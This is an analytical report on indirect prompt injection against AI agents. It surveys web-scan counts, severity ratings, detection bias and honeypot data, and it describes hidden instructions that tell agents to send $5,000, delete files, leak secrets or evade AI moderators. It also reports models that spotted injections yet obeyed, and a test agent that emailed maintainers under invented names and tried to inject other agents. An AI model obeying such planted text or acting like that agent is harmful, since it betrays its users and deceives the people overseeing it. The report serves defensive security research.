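# Why Minor Attacks Dominate Observed AI Abuse, and What They Predict About Serious Ones

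## The question and the terms it needs

Indirect prompt injection attacks an AI system through the material it reads. Someone puts instructions in a web page, an email or a document so that an AI system will read them and act on them, against the wishes of its user or operator. The attack matters most for AI agents, which take actions such as browsing, sending messages, running code or making payments, as well as producing text. Researchers have begun to search the public web for such instructions, on a large scale in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), and most of what they find is petty. It is not obvious what these petty attacks predict about serious attacks on more capable agents.

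Two examples show how widely these attacks range in seriousness. In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence teams reported that they had searched an archive of the public web and found a site whose source code contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent reading it to change its conversational tone. A month earlier, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described two sites with a hidden instruction to open a payment page and send $5,000 to an account the attackers controlled. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes similar sites, found by the security firm Zscaler, that push agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

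An agent that changed its tone and an agent that sent the money would have made the same mistake of treating text they were given to read as instructions to obey. The payment instruction doesn't require a cleverer trick than the prank, but it works only if the agent can make payments.

### Reading and obeying

The large language models inside these agents predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system instructs the model to score a CV that contains a hidden request for approval, and the model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text.

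The comparison in the title is with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers can remove the cause of that attack by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command. The database engine then treats whatever the visitor typed as data, even if it looks like a command. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Developers do label the parts of the text to distinguish the user's words from, for example, a fetched web page, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

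Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, a tool's output) and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the labels' effects. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in which every passage carried the user's label. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85 per cent on average, and as user text at only 2 per cent, so the internal activity followed style more than the label. The effect also appeared in agents' behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate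 rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. On this account, a command on a web page works because it is written the way a user would write it.

Getting the command in front of a model is also easy. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants planted in it. The programs that turn a web page into plain text for a model ignore styling, so they keep words that styling hides from a person. Four of the six instructions came through as ordinary page text. The conversion dropped the other two, which were in a comment in the page's code and an image description.

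Models don't always refuse when they notice something odd. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with an extra problem that no human reader could see. Both recognised that the document was peculiar but solved the hidden problem anyway. The request was harmless, so this is weak evidence about how they would treat a harmful one. But it does show that a stranger's text can add to what an assistant treats as its assigned work.

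Models do not obey everything they read. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" and keeps a log of cases, records a July 2026 test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models working as coding agents with their safeguards on. In a public challenge, 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running an older Anthropic model. But in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same coding product that worked 80 per cent of the time. As one reader pointed out to Willison, the attack exploited the files around the agent more than any planted instruction. The newest models are hard to inject, but the companies that build them decline to promise that they are immune. OpenAI, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully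 'solved'", and Gavish (2026) takes a similar position in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

### Jailbreaks, and what permissions do

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its safety rules. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion under the heading *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In a typical jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output and is attacking the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the request may break no safety rule at all. Sending $5,000 is an ordinary task for an agent that handles payments, but it is theft if the user never asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics wouldn't necessarily make it refuse that transfer.

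Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap, since an attacker may use jailbreaking techniques in an injected instruction. Usage also varies. Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of AI attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection, so a published total for "prompt injection" can include people misusing their own chatbots. The US standards agency NIST uses the narrower term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

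How much harm an injection can do depends on the agent's permissions, meaning what it is technically able and allowed to do on its user's behalf. David C compares the language model to a "confused deputy", the security engineer's name for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that an injection will sometimes work and plan for an attacker who can do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, Sewani likewise rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as a low-risk target and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact one.

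Some combinations of permissions are worse than any single permission. Willison's series *Prompt injection* gives a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta", under which an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. In October 2025, Meta extended the idea to cover agents that can change things as well as leak data. Its "Rule of Two" would let an agent work unsupervised with at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

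Meta's support chatbot could hand over an Instagram account to anyone who asked. In mid-2026, attackers took over well-known accounts by asking it to link new email addresses to the accounts. Willison thought this barely qualified as prompt injection, because the attackers hadn't hidden anything.

### Aim, ability, potential harm, actual harm

People discussing AI abuse tend to conflate four facts about an attack: what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do, what harm the attempt would cause if it worked, and what harm it did cause. An attack is often serious in one of these respects and minor in another.

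Google found web pages with instructions that would delete all the files on a user's machine if the user's AI assistant obeyed them. As far as Google could tell, the aim was mostly experiment or prank. The instructions showed little skill, and Google thought they were unlikely to succeed. Their potential effect was devastating, but Google reported no victims. Classifying them as pranks would leave out the potential harm, while "destructive attacks" would imply a determination that the author probably lacked.

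Palo Alto Networks' severity scale, which runs from low to critical, grades attacks by "attacker intent" but defines each grade partly by likely damage. A low-severity attack has a playful or protective aim, and a critical one has a destructive aim. This is sensible enough for a company deciding what to block, because an instruction written as a joke can still wipe a disk. But the scale is misleading as a description of attackers, because it has no category for someone who writes a catastrophic instruction without serious intent.

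Aim is also the hardest of the four to observe. Sewani examined one of the $5,000 pages and concluded from the exact sum, the payment link and the step-by-step directions that the instruction was "weaponized" and not just a probe. That may be right, but someone joking could also write an exact sum, and the payment account has a jokey name, so the specific directions are weak evidence of a serious aim. They are even weaker evidence of ability, because Sewani reports that the instruction was in a comment in the page's code, one of the two places from which instructions never got past the text extractors in Saxton's experiment. Many agents would not have read it.

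Ability matters because the same weakness gives different attackers very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers that Willison summarises, tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt after each failure. Attackers' success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. A prankster who pastes in a stock phrase and doesn't try again faces roughly the near-zero rate, while someone with money at stake can keep adapting and work towards the higher one.

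In an attack on the coding assistant Cline, ability and potential harm were high but the damage was slight. A researcher, Adnan Khan, had shown that an instruction planted in a public bug report could hijack the AI agent that sorted such reports, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Before the company dealt with the warning, an anonymous attacker exploited the flaw and published a tampered release. The release could have carried code to steal from everyone who installed it, but Willison notes that it installed another AI tool, OpenClaw, instead. Nobody knows what the attacker wanted.

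So "nuisance" and "serious" should be defined by potential harm, the most useful of the four. A nuisance attack would cause little lasting harm if it succeeded. A serious attack would cause large financial loss, data theft, destruction or physical harm. By this standard, the file-deleting prank is a serious attack that is unlikely to succeed. The request for a change of tone is a nuisance even if every agent on the web obeys it.

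Attacks on AI agents also differ from attacks that people or AI systems carry out with AI. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test with live internet access and some safeguards switched off. One agent in the test, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and emailed its maintainers under invented names. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. Because the AI was attacking people, the episode is weak evidence of how easily a stranger can hijack someone's shopping assistant. The two categories can overlap, though, and the same agent also tried a prompt injection on other coding agents. Google also expects injection to become cheaper to attempt for attackers who automate their work with AI.

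### Two quick readings

One response to the many petty prompt injections on the web is that the danger is exaggerated. The technique has been public since 2022 and anybody can publish a web page, yet people have mostly used it for play. Anyone defending this exaggeration reading has to show three things. The first is that the visible attempts resemble the hidden ones, including those sent by private email or aimed at a single company. The second is that serious attackers have stayed away for reasons that will last. If they stayed away because agents were unreliable and could do little, that reason disappears as agents improve and gain wider permissions. The third is that the serious attempts are too few or too weak to matter. Their small share of the total does not establish this, since one emptied company account does more harm than any number of unwanted jokes. Rehberger has warned against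 the reasoning behind this view, in which organisations assume they are secure because no attack has succeeded.

The rival view is that playful attacks are an early stage of serious crime. Google leans this way. It thinks attackers weigh effort and expense against benefit, and expects injection to grow in both scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets. The usual precedent is malware, which went from pranks to ransomware. But proponents of this view also have a lot to prove. They have to show how a prank on a web page makes a later theft more likely, whether through the same people, shared techniques or a growing market, and how thieves could turn a hijacked agent into money. They have to account for the nuisances that never became anything worse, as well as the ones that did. And they have to give a date or range of dates for when serious attacks will arrive, because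 "not yet" is compatible with any evidence.

Pranks may not be evidence about crimes, though both readings assume they are. If pranksters and thieves are different people responding to different incentives, a rise or fall in the number of pranks could be weak evidence about theft.

To judge how far that is true, we first count what attackers in the observed attempts tried to get agents to do. We then correct the counts for attacks that nobody sees and for differences in how much harm the attacks would cause. Next, we work out which attacks are worth an attacker's effort and compare the result with the history of malware, email and the web, including threats that stayed minor or arrived late. After checking it against the AI abuse of 2025 and 2026, we write a forecast and state what evidence would change it.

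## Count what attackers try to make AI agents do

Researchers who collect injected instructions usually sort them by goal and publish an intent distribution, which gives the share of instructions with each goal. The published distributions differ. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attempts to obtain data make up fewer than one in a thousand of the instructions. Palo Alto Networks places at least 38 per cent of what it saw in categories that it rates as high or critical in severity. Much of the gap probably comes from what the two teams counted and how they labelled it.

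### The largest count

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. That half covered 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts, a host being roughly one website. The search used 3,963 phrases typical of injections, including many ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The paper also collected 3,346 records by searching for similar phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

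A matching phrase is weak evidence of an attack, because tutorials on prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers therefore grouped the 31,206 matches by wording and setting and checked them, largely by hand, to decide whether each was an instruction to a machine or an example for a human reader. They kept 15,387 matches, on 11,722 pages. They kept fewer than half of the matches from Common Crawl (12,075 of 27,860). They accepted without checking every match in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. This seems safe enough, since hardly anyone would put a tutorial in a header.

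Injections are rare. In Common Crawl, the researchers found them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read a million random pages a day would encounter about eight of these pages. But agents don't read at random, and some kinds of site, such as job listings, have more injections than average. The Censys and Shodan records can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the researchers retrieved only records that matched their searches.

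If followed, 8,469 of the injections (55 per cent) would make a model produce garbage, typically random numbers, endless repetition or enough text to exhaust its capacity. Only 157, or 1 per cent, contain commands, for instance to delete a database or the files on a machine. In 13, or 0.08 per cent, the author tried to extract data, which in nine cases was only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and in four was other secrets. In 1,521, the author tried to influence reputations, for instance by getting an AI system to recommend a product, cite a page as the authority on its subject or write only favourable reviews. Job applicants promoting themselves account for 48 of these.

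The shares do not add up to 100 per cent because reviewers could give an injection several labels. The 15,387 injections have 20,249 labels across the six broad headings, so subtracting the harmless-looking labels from the total would give a meaningless number.

### Site owners among the attackers

Few of these people have broken into anything. Across the whole collection, 78.4 per cent of the injections came from the site's own operator, 20.1 per cent sat in material that platforms host for other people, and 1.4 per cent came from visitors' interactions with a site. In the Common Crawl material, the operator's share was 80.6 per cent.

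Many of the operators object to the programs that scrape their pages for AI companies. The researchers labelled 4,093 injections as data protection, meaning instructions not to reuse personal details or copyrighted work. They labelled 3,096 as attempts to identify bots. A typical one is an instruction for any AI filling in a form to include a particular word, which a human applicant would not see and so would not write. A smaller group is meant to make the agent reveal itself by contacting an outside address.

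*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* classifies garbage-output instructions as offensive and data-protection instructions as defensive, but the two mostly occur on the same sites. Of the 2,042 affected hosts, 1,840 have garbage-output instructions and 1,795 have data-protection instructions, so at least 1,593 must have both. On most of those hosts, both labels probably describe a single attempt by the site's owner to spoil the data that scrapers collect. "Attacker" doesn't describe such an owner well, although a reader's own AI assistant could receive the same garbage.

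A page's owner can still be malicious, since a fraudster who builds a scam site also operates it. The account that would receive the $5,000 in the payment instructions from section 1 shares its name with one of the two sites, so those pages are probably the work of their owner too. But the 80.6 per cent figure shows that, on the open web at least, most of these instructions don't come from criminals tampering with other people's respectable sites.

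### Injections, pages and hosts

The same collection gives different distributions depending on the unit. These are the shares of all injections, of all affected pages and of all affected hosts that carry each label:

| Label | Injections (15,387) | Pages (11,722) | Hosts (2,042) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage output | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| Data protection | 27% | 29% | 88% |
| Bot identification | 20% | 20% | 12% |
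| Reputation manipulation | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| Command injection | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Seeking data | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.5% |

Data protection accounts for about a quarter of the injections but almost nine-tenths of the hosts. Much of this difference is probably due to one copied text, a template that tells the model to return a fixed string indefinitely. It appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and nearly always once per host. A header named X-LLM appears on 1,017 hosts, so the template and the header are very likely the same thing, and a single program or hosting company could have put it on all of them.

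Counting injections has the opposite weakness, because a large site that repeats one instruction on every page can dominate the total. One host accounts for 2,180 injections, a seventh of the collection. The share of instructions that seek data is about six times as high when counted by host, mainly because nobody pasted them across hundreds of pages, but it is still only half of one per cent.

The ideal unit for predicting behaviour would be one person's decision to plant one kind of instruction. Nobody has counted these decisions, but the researchers found that 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the injections, so there were probably far fewer than 15,387 decisions.

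Many of the decisions to add injections were also old. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66 per cent of the copies available from a year before already contained an injection. A crawl like this counts every instruction still online that day, including jokes published years ago and forgotten, so its totals are not comparable to crime statistics, which count new offences.

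### How often models obeyed

The researchers also measured the compliance rate, the share of cases in which a model obeys an injected instruction. They drew 100 distinct injections, gave 13 models the page containing each one in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

The rate depended heavily on the format in which the model read the page. Averaged over all 13 models, it was 3.9 per cent for plain text, which has lost the signs that somebody hid the instruction, and 0.2 per cent for the server's raw response. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8 per cent. The rate for raw responses was low partly because in about a quarter of those runs the page was too long for the model to produce a usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

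Combined with the prevalence figure, this suggests that a model summarising random pages would obey an injection about once in every eight million pages. That estimate is very rough and covers only chance encounters, not attackers who can email an agent directly or lure it to a chosen page. The models in the test had no tools, so the experiment also can't show whether an agent would have run a command or made a payment.

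Compliance also depends on the user's request. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) gave test instructions to three Claude models working as coding agents. The models noticed the instructions and, by default, ignored them. When the prompt told them to do what the site said, they complied in seven of nine runs. The sample is tiny, but a user who asks an agent to follow a website's instructions removes much of its reason to refuse.

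### A harsher mix

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, the March 2026 report that described the $5,000 pages, shows a much more alarming mix of goals. It draws on telemetry, the observations that Palo Alto Networks collects as a security company. The most common goal is again trivial, with irrelevant output at 28.6 per cent. Data destruction is second at 14.2 per cent, followed by "AI content moderation bypass" at 9.5 per cent, which means persuading an AI reviewer to approve content such as a scam advertisement.

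Palo Alto Networks gives the figure for moderation bypass as 9.5 per cent in its text but 5.5 per cent in the written description stored with the pie chart. The 9.5 figure is almost certainly right, because it brings the slices to a total of 99.5 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent using the other figure. Moderation bypass also could not be in the top three at 5.5 per cent, since three other named goals would be ahead of it. The chart of hiding methods has a similar mismatch, and there the figure in the text brings the total to 100 per cent.

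The company rates data destruction as critical. It rates moderation bypass, unauthorised transactions (6.2 per cent) and "SEO poisoning" (8.1 per cent), which means getting AI systems to recommend a malicious site, as high. These four categories add up to 38 per cent. Another 24.8 per cent is labelled "Others", which could include both harmless anti-scraping notices and attempts to leak confidential data. Depending on what "Others" contains, the high and critical share could be from 38 to about 63 per cent, and the low-severity share from 29 to about 53 per cent. The chart therefore doesn't show whether nuisances are a majority, even by the company's own labels.

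If only destruction and unauthorised transactions count as serious, the serious share is 20.4 per cent, about half the earlier figure. Some of those transactions are small. One published example is an attempt to make an agent buy a $45 pair of running shoes, and another asks for a donation. Moderation bypass could reasonably be counted as serious or minor, because a scam advertisement that gets past an AI reviewer may take modest sums from many people, which would add up to a large loss.

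Attacks labeled critical can also come from quite different people. One published example combines an order to stop scraping with commands that would wipe and crash the machine reading the page. This attack could do serious harm, but its author appears to share the aim of site owners who are defending their content. Another example labeled critical is a line in a personal website's copyright notice, which Palo Alto Networks interprets as an attempt to extract a company's contact details.

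Differences in labelling can't explain the whole gap, because destruction has a fairly plain meaning and its share still differs. It is 14.2 per cent in the security company's telemetry, compared with about 1 per cent for all command injection in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The most likely reason is how the samples were collected. A security company gathers telemetry to catch malicious sites, while Common Crawl includes blogs and shops whether or not they pose a threat.

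Another possible reason is that the company did not publish the number of cases or say whether the shares refer to pages or to single instructions. The scam advertisement it reported in December 2025 contained 24 separate injection attempts on one page. If the shares refer to instructions and there were about 250 in total, that page alone would account for the whole 9.5 per cent. There may well have been thousands, in which case the page would barely affect the share.

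The examples in such reports skew even more towards severe attacks than the totals do. Of the 12 cases the company describes in detail, eight are rated high or critical and only two are rated low. That is understandable in a report that warns customers about a threat, but readers who remember the examples will overestimate the share of attacks that are severe.

### Google's scan and its 32 per cent rise

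Google's teams also searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases. They had Gemini judge the intent of each match and whether the text was out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand. They describe harmless pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and small numbers of attempts at theft or destruction. They also have a category that the other teams lack, "helpful guidance", for site owners who ask an AI summariser to add useful context. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be playing or experimenting. The teams saw no significant use, in the theft attempts, of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

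Google did not publish each category's share. The only figure it gave about them is that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace at which it would triple in a year.

This rise is hard to interpret without the underlying count. A 32 per cent increase could be from 25 cases to 33, which chance could easily produce, or from 2,500 to 3,300. If cases arise independently, the difference between a count of n and a later count of 1.32n has a standard deviation of about √(2.32n), so the rise of 0.32n exceeds two standard deviations only when n is above about 90. But people copy injections from one another, so the cases aren't independent and the starting count would have to be larger still. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

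The malicious category covers theft and destruction, including the file-deleting pranks from section 1, so some of the increase could come from nastier pranks. Still, Google repeated the same scan on several versions of the archive, which is the right way to look for a trend, and none of the other teams did that for malicious cases. The 32 per cent increase is weak evidence of growth, though one more number would make it much stronger.

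### Ten payloads and thirty sites

Of the ten cases that Sewani published for Forcepoint, four look serious. Two would send money, one would delete files and one asks for a secret key. Because Sewani chose the cases, that proportion doesn't show how common such attacks are. Some of the cases also look less threatening on inspection. The request for a secret key comes with an order not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so the page may be a puzzle for players. Another instruction, which tries to make Claude refuse to answer, is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code. A third invokes copyright and then asks for a poem about corn.

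Counting copies of an attack instead of the hosts they appear on can lead an expert to overestimate how widespread it is. A gaming site's hidden text tells AI systems to send users to that site and then stop. Sewani calls this one of the most widely deployed patterns in the wild. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* lists a template that closely fits this description, including the final order to stop. The template has 1,262 copies, all on a single host.

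Sewani also argues that identical wording on different sites suggests organised tooling, but copying seems a simpler explanation. The phrase about ignoring previous instructions has been an internet joke since 2024, so people who want to tease a chatbot naturally use it. The larger study also found heavy reuse of templates, but reports that its data do not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the Google and Forcepoint reports, says that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

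The newest of these counts has the mildest mix of attempts. In October 2026 Andrews, who works for the agent-security company Signals Corps, published a scan of the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of the September 2026 Common Crawl. Headers addressed to AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and almost all of these headers only point agents to another resource, such as a file written for agents. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A few asked for real actions, which would work only on an agent with the right access, such as access to a database. Andrews counted each site once, even if it repeated the same joke on a thousand pages. A week later Signals Corps published a second scan, of 113,457 sites that offer a file of guidance for AI systems, and found injection attempts in two of them.

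These figures suggest that ordinary communication between websites and agents is growing alongside injections, and a careless search would confuse the two. Andrews estimates that a detector that looked only at header names would have flagged 910 sites by mistake. The figures do not show that injection is declining, because headers are only one hiding place and nobody has repeated the October 2025 scan of whole pages.

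### Earlier surveys

In 2024, researchers at the security company Kaspersky investigated whether anyone was using indirect injection outside the laboratory and published their findings on its blog, Securelist. They searched the web and the company's own collections of scam pages and emails, and found just under a thousand pages with wording typical of injections. The ones they judged to be injections had four uses: influencing hiring, advertising a product, protesting against AI, and taunting accounts suspected of being bots.

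Researchers in an earlier study found no scam page or email that used injection for a malicious purpose. They did find an instruction to delete every file on a machine, but treated it as a joke because they thought the idea of a model with both internet access and full control of a computer was "too naive". Many coding agents now have internet access and can run commands, and Palo Alto Networks rates a very similar instruction as critical. The motives of the people who write these instructions may not have changed. Some of the apparent growth in serious attacks since 2024 therefore comes from rating similar instructions as more serious, even if the higher rating is justified.

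The absence of data theft in 2024 does not show that theft is new. At the 2025 crawl's rate of 0.08 per cent, a thousand injections would contain fewer than one case on average, so a survey of that size could easily have found none. The scam advertisement of December 2025 is better evidence of change, because Kaspersky had earlier searched a collection of scam pages for this kind of trick and found nothing. But Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks used different collections, and Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which the trick worked on a real advertisement reviewer.

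*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, shows how much the source of the cases matters. It sorted 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used AI against other people, for example by imitating a voice, which is a different subject from attacks on AI agents. The study found only two real-world compromises of AI systems: a tool artists use to spoil their images for any model that trains on them, and a chatbot that somebody rebuilt to answer without restrictions. All the prompt injections in the collection came from research.

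The distribution of goals differs greatly from that in the web scans. Shaping public opinion accounts for 27 per cent, making money from products and services for 21 per cent, and fraud for 18 per cent. The paper describes these as shares of cases, but its table gives shares of 249 tactic-goal pairings, since one case could involve several tactics. Journalists report on harm and scandal, so they don't cover a hidden request for a poem. A web crawler collects such requests but misses fraud. Companies' records of the accounts they have banned differ from both sources, and belong with the events of 2025 and 2026.

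Marchal and colleagues also found that most of the misuse took little technical skill. Yet in one of their cases, a finance worker sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with AI-generated colleagues. Simple methods can cause large losses, so the simplicity of most web injections is poor evidence that they will stay harmless.

### Reading a table of intents

Set side by side, the counts of injected instructions look like this:

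| Source | Where the cases came from | What it counted | Most common goal | Goals closest to serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Common Crawl, October 2025, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 injections | Garbage output, 55% | Commands, 1%; data, 0.08% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own telemetry | Not published | Irrelevant output, 28.6% | Destruction, 14.2%; payments, 6.2% |
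| Google | Common Crawl, November 2025 to February 2026 | Not published | Pranks and experiments, no share given | A small number |
| Sewani | Cases chosen from threat hunting | 10 payloads | None | 4 of 10 |
| Andrews | Headers in Common Crawl, September 2026 | 30 sites | Pranks, 22 of 30 | A few |
| Securelist | Web searches, scam pages and emails, 2024 | Under 1,000 pages | Four uses, no shares given | None that it took seriously |

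A few rules help in using a table like this one.

- Find out what a single item is, and how many of them one author could have produced. If the publisher gives no count, the shares are good for a rough ranking and little else.
- Check that the list of labels has room for the attack in question. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* has no label for unauthorised payments. A payment instruction would have ended up under some other heading, so the lack of a payments row is no evidence that there were none.
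- Look at how the cases got into the sample before treating a proportion as an estimate. Hand-picked cases can prove that a kind of attack exists, which is what Sewani was trying to do.
- Sort the cases again by potential harm. Severity ratings from different companies are not comparable until somebody has done this.
- Don't count the same evidence twice. One of the $5,000 pages appears in both the Forcepoint and the Palo Alto Networks reports, and three of the six rows rely on Common Crawl. Agreement among those three is worth less than agreement among three independent samples.
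- Apply the shares only to the kind of place they came from. Almost everything in the table was on a page that anyone could open, and a thief who wants to reach one company's agent has little reason to publish the instruction there.

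## Correct the counts for hidden attacks and unequal harm

Searches of the public web find the attacks that are easiest to detect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched for phrases taken from research papers, blog posts and published demonstrations, along with variants made by swapping in synonyms. The researchers considered machine-learning detectors but found them too expensive for more than a billion pages, and they call their phrase matching "necessarily approximate". Checking the matches by hand removed false alarms but could not recover instructions that no phrase had matched. The paper also reports that 99 per cent of the injections try to override the model's task directly. That figure partly reflects the search, since many of the search phrases are instructions of that kind.

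A careful attacker can easily avoid such a search. The experiments on role confusion in section 1 suggest that an injection works when it reads like a request from the user, and nobody can list every phrase a user might write. The attacker can also use an email or a shared document that no crawler visits. Google acknowledges that its scan may miss unusual wording and leaves out most social media. An attacker with a single target also needs only one copy of the instruction, while a prankster may paste the same joke on hundreds of pages. These factors lower the detection rate, which is the share of attacks of a given kind that observers notice, and the drop is probably largest for serious attacks.

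### What unequal detection does to a share

Suppose attackers make 900 nuisance attempts and 100 serious ones. If observers notice 60 per cent of the nuisance attempts and 5 per cent of the serious ones, they see 540 nuisance attempts and 5 serious ones. They would report that serious attacks make up 0.9 per cent of attempts (5 of 545), when the true share is 10 per cent.

The same distortion is easier to calculate with odds, here the number of serious attacks for each nuisance:

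observed odds = true odds × (detection rate for serious attacks ÷ detection rate for nuisances)

In the example the true odds are 1 to 9 and the detection rates differ by a factor of 12, so the observed odds are 1 to 108. Anyone who knew both rates could work back from the observed odds to the true share. Nobody knows the rates for attacks on AI agents, but the formula still shows how large the gap in detection would have to be to produce a given true share. Attempts to obtain data made up 0.08 per cent of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. If the other injections were 12 times as likely to be detected, the true share would be about 1 per cent. For a true share of 10 per cent, they would have to be about 130 times as likely. Careful data thieves might be that hard to detect, but anyone who claims that a large share of attacks is hidden should state the detection rates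 they assume.

The correction fails when a detection rate is zero. A web crawl contains no private email, so it would show no emailed injections whether attackers had sent none or a million.

Several dozen serious attacks could occur without observers noticing any, even if they had some chance of noticing each one. If 58 took place and observers had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each, the chance that they noticed none would be 0.95^58, or about 5 per cent.

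A change in the detection rate can also look like a change in the number of attacks. If the detection rate for malicious injections rose from 5 to 6.6 per cent, observers would see 32 per cent more of them, the same rise that Google reported, even if attackers had planted no more than before. Google repeated the same scan each time, so a change in the scan can't explain the rise. But the scan would still have caught a larger share of injections if more attackers had started copying a well-known phrase.

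### Why the counts can also be too high

Errors in the counts can run in both directions. Most of the cases Palo Alto Networks chose to describe in detail were severe (Section 2), and a company that sells protection gains when its customers worry. Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) quotes an earlier complaint that the bodies collecting security statistics, such as vendors and police, "have a vested interest in under- or over-reporting". A vendor has more reason to exaggerate, while a company that has lost money to an attack may prefer not to report it.

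Honest mistakes can distort the counts as much as self-interest can, because nuisances are so numerous. Suppose that analysts in the invented example misread 5 per cent of the 540 visible nuisances as serious. That adds 27 false cases to the 5 real ones and raises the apparent serious share to 5.9 per cent, which is closer to the true 10 per cent, but only by accident. Anyone who studied those 32 "serious" cases to learn how thieves work would mostly be studying nuisances. Florêncio and Herley describe the same problem in surveys of crime victims. If 1 per cent of people have suffered a crime and another 1 per cent habitually make things up, as many as half of the reported cases could be false.

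Security tests are a common source of such mistakes, because a tester sends much the same thing as an attacker. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, recorded a visitor who tried to plant an instruction in a language model to send users' data to an outside address. The address was under example.com, which internet authorities reserve for documentation, so nobody could have collected the data. The same visitor labelled some requests with the catalogue numbers of known software flaws, but some of those numbers didn't exist or were unrelated to the request. This looks more like an automated test than a theft in progress, although a thief might well run the same test first.

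### What decoys add

Elzer and colleagues caught that visitor with a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users that researchers set up to watch whoever turns up. A honeypot can record an attack in wording nobody has seen before, and it doesn't rely on a victim to report the attack. But it attracts only people who are looking for that kind of target.

Their decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Four of them recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses over 84 days ending in September 2026. About 79 per cent of the requests only checked which models or software version the machine had. But some visitors tried to read cloud credentials or to run code that mines cryptocurrency. In 27 requests, somebody tried to alter a model so that its users would see a request for a Bitcoin donation.

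A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so a table of requests would mostly reflect a few very persistent machines. Even the harmless queries are ambiguous, since both research scanners and criminals looking for targets send them.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports a more clearly serious attack on a decoy that imitated a range of AI services on one server for eight weeks. Of the 2,342 addresses that contacted the decoy, 71 per cent sent only one request, but three sent 601 requests carrying a program written to steal cloud credentials. The program would have hidden whatever it found inside the server's ordinary reply, so a defender who watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it. A second version, which could search more cloud systems, arrived three days later, but the decoy ran neither version.

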